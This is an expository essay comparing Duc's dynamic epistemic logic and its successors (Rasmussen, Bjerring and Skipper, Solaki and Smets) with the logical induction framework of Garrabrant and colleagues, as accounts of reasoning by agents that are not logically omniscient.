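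Duc had anticipated models of this kind in the thesis and thought them of little use. A semantics should explain knowledge in terms of something simpler and provide an independent check on the axioms. In Duc's view, models made of sentences do neither, because they only restate the agent's reasoning rules. For example, persistence holds in a model if sentences never leave the list, which is just what the axiom requires.

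The complaint about explanation is right, but it undervalues the models. Completeness guarantees that every principle that holds in all the models can be derived from the axioms. The models can also be used to show that a formula is not a theorem, which is hard to do by searching for proofs. But they give no reason to accept persistence to someone who doubts it.

### Naming the steps and counting their cost

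Rasmussen brings back the named rules that Duc had merged into F_i, and gives each rule a cost, a whole number that represents the time it takes to apply. ⟨R⟩^λ A means that A holds after some use of rule R at cost λ. An agent who knows ¬¬A and A → B can come to know A ∧ B by eliminating the double negation (DN), then using modus ponens, then conjunction introduction:

K¬¬A ∧ K(A → B) → ⟨DN⟩^ν ⟨MP⟩^μ ⟨CI⟩^κ K(A ∧ B)

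The total is ν + μ + κ. Each rule has its own axiom, so we can describe an agent who can't use modus ponens by leaving out that rule's axiom.

One of Rasmussen's general axioms causes trouble, however. The succession axiom, A3, concerns two stretches of reasoning, written ⟨‡⟩ and ⟨†⟩, either of which may be empty:

⟨‡⟩A ∧ ⟨†⟩B → ⟨‡⟩⟨†⟩(A ∧ B)

The intended use is harmless. If an agent could come to know one thing by modus ponens and another by a different rule, she could do both in turn and know both. But A and B can be any formulas at all. Let the first stretch be empty and let A be "she does not know p". Let the second be one use of modus ponens, and let B be "she knows p". The axiom then becomes:

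¬Kp ∧ ⟨MP⟩^μ Kp → ⟨MP⟩^μ(¬Kp ∧ Kp)

So whenever an agent could learn p by modus ponens, there is a use of modus ponens after which she both knows p and doesn't know it. This absurd result doesn't obviously make Rasmussen's system inconsistent, because the system has no counterpart of Duc's rule R2, by which theorems still hold after any amount of thinking. If such a rule were added, there could be no state in which she both knows p and doesn't, and A3 would then imply that she already knows whatever she could learn by modus ponens. This would bring back axiom K, and with it a large part of logical omniscience.

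One possible repair uses Duc's notion of persistence and lets A3 carry a formula through later reasoning only if the formula is persistent. "She does not know p" is not persistent, so this restriction rules out the bad instance. The example with three rules still works, because it only needs to carry along what the agent already knows. The axioms for individual rules need the same restriction, since each also preserves everything else that was true before the inference.

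Rasmussen left the semantics for later work, and Bjerring and Skipper then developed a semantics for belief. Their models use impossible worlds, and an agent still believes whatever is true in all the worlds she considers possible. Reasoning adds sentences to those worlds. Suppose she considers two worlds possible, one containing p, p → q and r, and the other containing p, p → q and not-r. She doesn't yet believe q, but one use of modus ponens adds q to both worlds, and then she does. In general, ⟨n⟩Bq is true if n steps of reasoning are enough to add q to every world she considers possible that doesn't already contain it.

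Rasmussen's unrestricted succession axiom is false in these models because an agent can lack a belief now and have it after one step, but she can't lack it and have it at the same time.

In Bjerring and Skipper's main theorem, the steps of reasoning add up. If an agent can come to believe p in 1 step and p → q in 2, she can come to believe q in 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, where the last step is modus ponens. Because she never loses what she has added, she can also combine lines of thought that DES4 leaves separate. If the derivations of p and p → q share a step, she may need fewer than four.

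This semantics only partly escapes Duc's complaint. It keeps Hintikka's idea that to believe something is to exclude the worlds where it isn't true. But an impossible world may be any incomplete set of sentences. An agent's list of beliefs can therefore be the only world she considers possible, in which case the model is again just a growing list.

We can't tell from these step counts when an agent will have to stop. In *The Effort of Reasoning* (2018), Anthia Solaki and Sonja Smets specify how much of resources such as time and memory each rule uses, and give the agent a limited supply. She can apply a rule only if she has enough left, and applying it leaves less for the next. Modus tollens (from "if A then B" and not-B, infer not-A) can use more than modus ponens, as it seems to for most people. This restores the resource condition that DES4 left out.

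### When more time wouldn't help

All these repairs attribute agents' failure to know the consequences of what they know to a lack of resources. In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2020), Peter Hawke, Aybüke Özgün and Francesco Berto argue instead that the basic problem arises for any agent, however powerful, and that much of it concerns subject matter. A sentence's meaning includes what it is about as well as the conditions under which it is true. "It is raining" entails "it is raining or some quarks are charmed", but the second sentence is partly about quarks. Someone who has never come across the idea of a quark can know the first without knowing the second, and faster reasoning wouldn't help her.

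This directly challenges DES4. Duc's rule R4 lets an agent who knows A come to know "A or B" just by thinking, for any objective sentence B. That is plausible only if she already understands B. A defender could restrict the language to sentences the agent understands, much as Fagin and Halpern restrict explicit knowledge to sentences she is aware of. Within that language, the time and effort of reasoning could still explain why she hasn't yet drawn a particular conclusion. But Duc's logic would then need a separate account of how she acquires new concepts, because none of the reasoning steps in DES4 supplies them.

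## How does Duc's logic compare with logical induction?

In Duc's logic, an agent either knows a sentence or doesn't, which isn't much help when she must act before she has worked out whether the sentence is true. This problem is central to agent foundations, the theory of idealised artificial agents, because such agents often have to choose before they have computed what their options lead to. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of FairBot, a program that plays games against opponents whose source code it can read. FairBot cooperates if it can prove, within a fixed budget, that its opponent will cooperate too. If it finds no proof, it defects, no matter how likely its opponent was to cooperate.

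FairBot cannot handle logical uncertainty, uncertainty about statements whose truth is already settled by logic or computation but that the agent hasn't worked out. Logical induction is a theory of how a computable reasoner can assign probabilities to such statements and revise those probabilities over time. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley published it in 2016.

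### Why ordinary probability is not enough

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts two ways of being unsure what a computer will output. You may not know its input, because someone chose it by tossing a coin. Or you may know the input and the program but not have worked out the result, perhaps because it depends on the 87,653rd decimal digit of π. In the second case you can find the answer just by thinking.

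Standard probability theory covers only the first case, because it assumes a form of logical omniscience that concerns certainty instead of knowledge. If A entails B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. This follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" entails it, and anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain about the digit.

The usual defence of these laws is that an agent who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets on which she is sure to lose money. But a bookie can construct one by knowing a logical fact that the agent doesn't, so only an omniscient agent is safe from every bookie. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that a rational agent need only be safe from bookies who know no more than she does. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, endorse Ellery Eells's objection that an agent then counts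 as rational as long as she hasn't noticed that her probabilities conflict, however obvious the conflict is. Logical induction avoids this by limiting the bookies' computing power instead of their knowledge.

### A market in mathematical statements

The theory has four main ingredients:

- A deductive process lists proved sentences day by day. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets D_1 ⊆ D_2 ⊆ D_3 and so on. For example, D_n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
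- A market gives each sentence A a price P_n(A) between 0 and 1 on each day n. A share in A is worth $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise, so the price can serve as a probability.
- A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at the day's prices. It is efficiently computable if a program can produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.
- A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited gains at bounded risk. To make this precise, take the value of its holdings on each day n under every assignment of true and false that obeys propositional logic and makes everything in D_n true. The trader exploits the market if the set of all these values, over all days, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

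A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader might lose everything it has spent. Afterwards, every share is certainly worth $1, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit, and the market is not a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm simulates more traders each day, keeps each within a budget, and combines them into one. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount. Such prices exist because the definition requires trading strategies to be continuous, so a small change in price never causes a jump in the amount a trader buys or sells. If a trader would buy at one price and sell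 at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

### Three theorems

The main results assume a consistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic, and a deductive process that eventually rules out exactly the assignments of true and false that the theory rules out.

For every sentence A, the price P_n(A) converges to a limit, P_∞(A), as n grows. If the price kept swinging by more than some fixed amount, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever.

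The limiting prices P_∞ are coherent, meaning that they define a probability distribution over the assignments of true and false that are consistent with the theory. The price of every theorem therefore converges to 1, and the price of every refutable sentence converges to 0. If the theory proves that A and B are not both true, then P_∞(A ∨ B) = P_∞(A) + P_∞(B).

**Provability induction.** Let A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on be theorems, where a program can write down A_n in time polynomial in n. Then P_n(A_n), the price of A_n on day n, tends to 1 as n grows. If the sentences are refutable instead, it tends to 0. The proofs can be arbitrarily long. If the price of the theorem A_n on day n fell clearly below 1 infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect the profit.

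A program can compute each day's prices but not the prices they converge to. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) finds a similar tension in inductive logic, which traditionally analyses inductive reasoning by assigning probabilities to sentences. When the language includes arithmetic, several natural ways of assigning them give probabilities that no program can compute.

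### Duc's agent as a deductive process

Duc's growing stock of knowledge closely resembles the deductive process in logical induction. One such process lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic by length of proof. We can read K_i and ⟨F_i⟩ here as we did for the growing list that showed NEC failing in DES4. If A and A → B are on the list, then B is a theorem and will appear later, as DE1 requires. Everything listed is true if Peano arithmetic is sound, as DE2 requires. So for objective sentences this process behaves as a Duc agent, although it follows one fixed order, whereas DES4 lets an agent choose between lines of thought.

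Logical induction adds prices, and a list of what an agent knows contains too little information to set them for sentences that aren't on the list. If every listed sentence had price 1 and every other sentence had price 0, the prices of theorems would still have limit 1. But a sentence that arithmetic neither proves nor refutes would stay at 0 forever, and so would its negation. Since exactly one of the two is true, a trader who bought one share of each every day would gain $1 a day at no risk. This doesn't count against Duc, since not knowing A is different from giving it probability 0.

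DES4 is a set of axioms for describing agents, and an agent that satisfies its objective part is easy to build, since a program that lists theorems is enough. The logical induction criterion also describes a class of reasoners, but showing that any computable reasoner satisfies it took a substantial proof.

On the other hand, Duc's approach makes it easier to see why an agent believes something. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". The paper cites Konolige and some later work on how non-omniscient agents update their beliefs, and explains that logical induction differs by using first-order logic instead of special operators for knowledge. Neither this paper nor the 2016 paper cites Duc, so there is no evidence that his work influenced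 logical induction.

### A distant digit of π

Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, to pick out remote digits of π. On the usual definition, Ack(1,1), Ack(2,2) and Ack(3,3) are 3, 7 and 61, but Ack(4,4) has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms. Let A_n be the sentence "the digit of π at position Ack(n,n) is a 7".

To apply Duc's logic here, we have to add axioms of arithmetic so that the agent can derive the results of calculations. We can then describe her position on A_4 like this:

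¬K_i A_4 ∧ ¬K_i ¬A_4 ∧ (⟨F_i⟩K_i A_4 ∨ ⟨F_i⟩K_i ¬A_4)

The agent doesn't know whether the digit is a 7, but she can find out. We would have to do the calculation ourselves to say which answer she would reach. The formula also treats "it is a 7" and "it is not a 7" alike, though most people would much rather bet on the second.

A logical inductor can do better if the digits are pseudorandom in the following sense. Each sentence A_n gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. A weight of 1 includes A_n, a weight of 0 leaves it out, and weights in between count it partially. An efficient program must produce the weights, but it may use the market's prices if the weights depend on them continuously. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such choice of weights, the weighted share of true sentences among the first n tends to p as n grows.

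If the theory can prove or refute each A_n, an efficient program can write the sentences down, and they are pseudorandom with frequency p, then P_n(A_n) tends to p. So if no efficient method can pick out positions where 7s are unusually common or rare, the price of A_n on day n tends to 1/10. The same goes for the other nine digits. The theorem doesn't show that the digits of π meet this condition, so it has to be assumed. Even without that assumption, the ten prices for a position add up to nearly 1 when n is large. The price of any fixed A_n tends to 0 or 1 over time, because the deductive process eventually proves or refutes it.

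The digits have to be remote for this to work, because a program can compute the nth digit of π in time polynomial in n. If A_n were about the nth digit, a trader could calculate the answer on day n, and the prices would have to approach the correct answers instead of 1/10.

The theorem is about the long run, so it guarantees nothing about A_4 on day 4. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one however you change its prices on any finite number of days. DES4 requires just as little of what an agent knows at any given moment.

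### Believing before proving

Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the theory can't prove this in general. Let B_n be the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2". Each B_n can be proved by running the program on input n.

Duc's Theorem 8, which covers propositional logic, guarantees that the agent can eventually know each theorem. Extended to arithmetic, it would cover each B_n, but the agent would have to derive each one separately, however many earlier ones she had checked. A logical inductor instead learns the pattern. By provability induction, its price for B_n on day n tends to 1, even if the run on input n finishes long after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

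This means, however, that a logical inductor can give a high probability to a false sentence, whereas by DE2 everything Duc's agent knows is true.

For a single theorem, as opposed to a sequence, logical induction guarantees little more than Duc's logic does. The theorem's price tends to 1, but we can't say in general how soon, just as we can't say in general when Duc's agent would reach a theorem of arithmetic. If a program could calculate, for each sentence, a deadline by which it would be on her list if it were provable, we could test any sentence for provability in arithmetic by checking her list at the deadline, but no such general test exists. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly prove that no computable function gives, for each theorem, a day after which its price stays within a chosen distance of 1.

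### Changing one's mind and knowing one's mind

Duc's agent can only gain knowledge, while the probabilities a logical inductor assigns can rise and fall. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. This was a reason to be more confident in the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, although it didn't prove it. In DES4, learning Zhang's theorem adds to what the agent knows but can't make the conjecture more probable.

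Duc left open the problem of how an agent should revise her knowledge when she finds it inconsistent. Logical induction doesn't solve that problem, because it revises only the prices. The deductive process never withdraws a sentence, and the main theorems assume the underlying theory is consistent.

Logical induction goes much further than Duc's logic on beliefs about beliefs. Duc bans ⟨F_i⟩ inside K_i to keep out implicit references to later times, whereas logical induction makes such references explicit with dates. The market is a computable sequence, so a theory that can describe programs can also express sentences such as "the price of A on day 1,000 is above 0.95". The market has prices for these sentences too. An agent deciding whether to work on a problem could use those prices to estimate her chances of settling it by a certain day.

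If the price of A_n on day n is clearly between two bounds, the sentence saying so has a price near 1 on the same day. If the price is clearly outside the bounds, that sentence has a price near 0. As n grows, the margin required by "clearly" and the error allowed by "near" both shrink to zero. These guarantees give an approximate form of negative introspection, indexed by day. Duc had to leave negative introspection out of DES4.

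The current price of A_n also approaches the market's current expectation of its price on a chosen later day. So a logical inductor can't go on expecting to become more confident tomorrow without becoming more confident today. It also trusts its later judgement. Conditional on its later price for a sentence being above 0.95, its current price for that sentence is at least about 0.95. Duc's DE7 expresses a similar idea, that an agent can come to trust her own knowledge.

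Sentences about prices could lead to paradox. Let C_n be the sentence "the price of C_n on day n is below 0.5". If the price is below 0.5, C_n is true and its shares are too cheap. Otherwise C_n is false and they are too expensive. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5, no price would be stable. But their strategies must be continuous, so a stable price exists, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it tends to 0.5. The paradox doesn't arise in Duc's logic because its language can't express C_n.

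### Making decisions

Suppose someone offers the agent a bet for 20 cents that pays $1 if a distant digit of π is a 7. We can use Duc's algorithmic knowledge to work out whether she has time to calculate the digit before the offer closes. If she doesn't, Duc's logic can't help her decide any further. But if she gives a 7 a probability of 1/10, the bet is worth 10 cents, so she should turn it down. When a mistake would be disastrous, though, she may want to act only on what she has proved, and then she needs Duc's concept of knowledge.

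Neither theory gives a useful guarantee of speed. Duc has to add time limits from outside the logic. The logical induction algorithm searches through all efficient trading strategies by brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal".

Neither theory includes a rule for choosing what to think about. In DES4, a course of thought can be any series of steps, useful or not. There is also no obvious way to focus the logical induction algorithm on a particular problem, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that another program could choose what to think about, using a partly trained logical inductor to identify facts that are likely to be relevant.

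Both theories also lack an account of what would follow if a false logical statement were true. A deterministic program choosing among three actions has to evaluate what would happen if it output each one. It will output only one, so at least two of these suppositions contradict the facts about its own code. In DES4, ¬A → (A → B) is a tautology, so an agent who knows that A is false can come to know both "if A then B" and "if A then not B" for every objective B. A logical inductor may have sensible conditional probabilities while A is still unrefuted, but nobody has proved that it must. Once the probability of A reaches 0, the 2016 definition sets the probability of everything, given A, to 1. Yet in 1993, before Fermat's last theorem was proved, mathematicians could draw a specific conclusion from the supposition that it was false, which was that certain elliptic curves would be non-modular.

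### Degrees of belief that depend on reasoning

Skipper and Bjerring's work connects the two approaches because it applies step-by-step reasoning to degrees of belief. They trace probabilistic omniscience to two principles: an agent is at least as confident of B as of A whenever A entails B, and she is certain of every tautology. Weakening these principles leads to a dilemma very similar to Duc's.

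Daniel Garber, for example, limited the principles to a small language containing only the sentences relevant to the agent's current problem. Skipper and Bjerring reply that even a small language contains tautologies too complicated for anyone to recognise. They add that people fall short of omniscience mainly because their resources for reasoning are limited, not because their language is restricted. Hacking, by contrast, did not require the agent to respect any entailment, however trivial. His agent therefore need not be omniscient, but she also shows no sign of being able to reason.

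Skipper and Bjerring propose instead to represent what an agent can and cannot infer with her limited resources, so that the laws of probability still constrain her beliefs without making her omniscient. In their example, an employee wants to ask for a pay rise. She knows that her boss is generous only on days when the boss cycles to work, sees no bicycle in the rack, and decides to wait. Skipper and Bjerring think a solution to the omniscience problem must capture this basic ability to reason. The logical induction criterion doesn't require an agent to make such an inference on any particular day, because it constrains only her beliefs in the long run.
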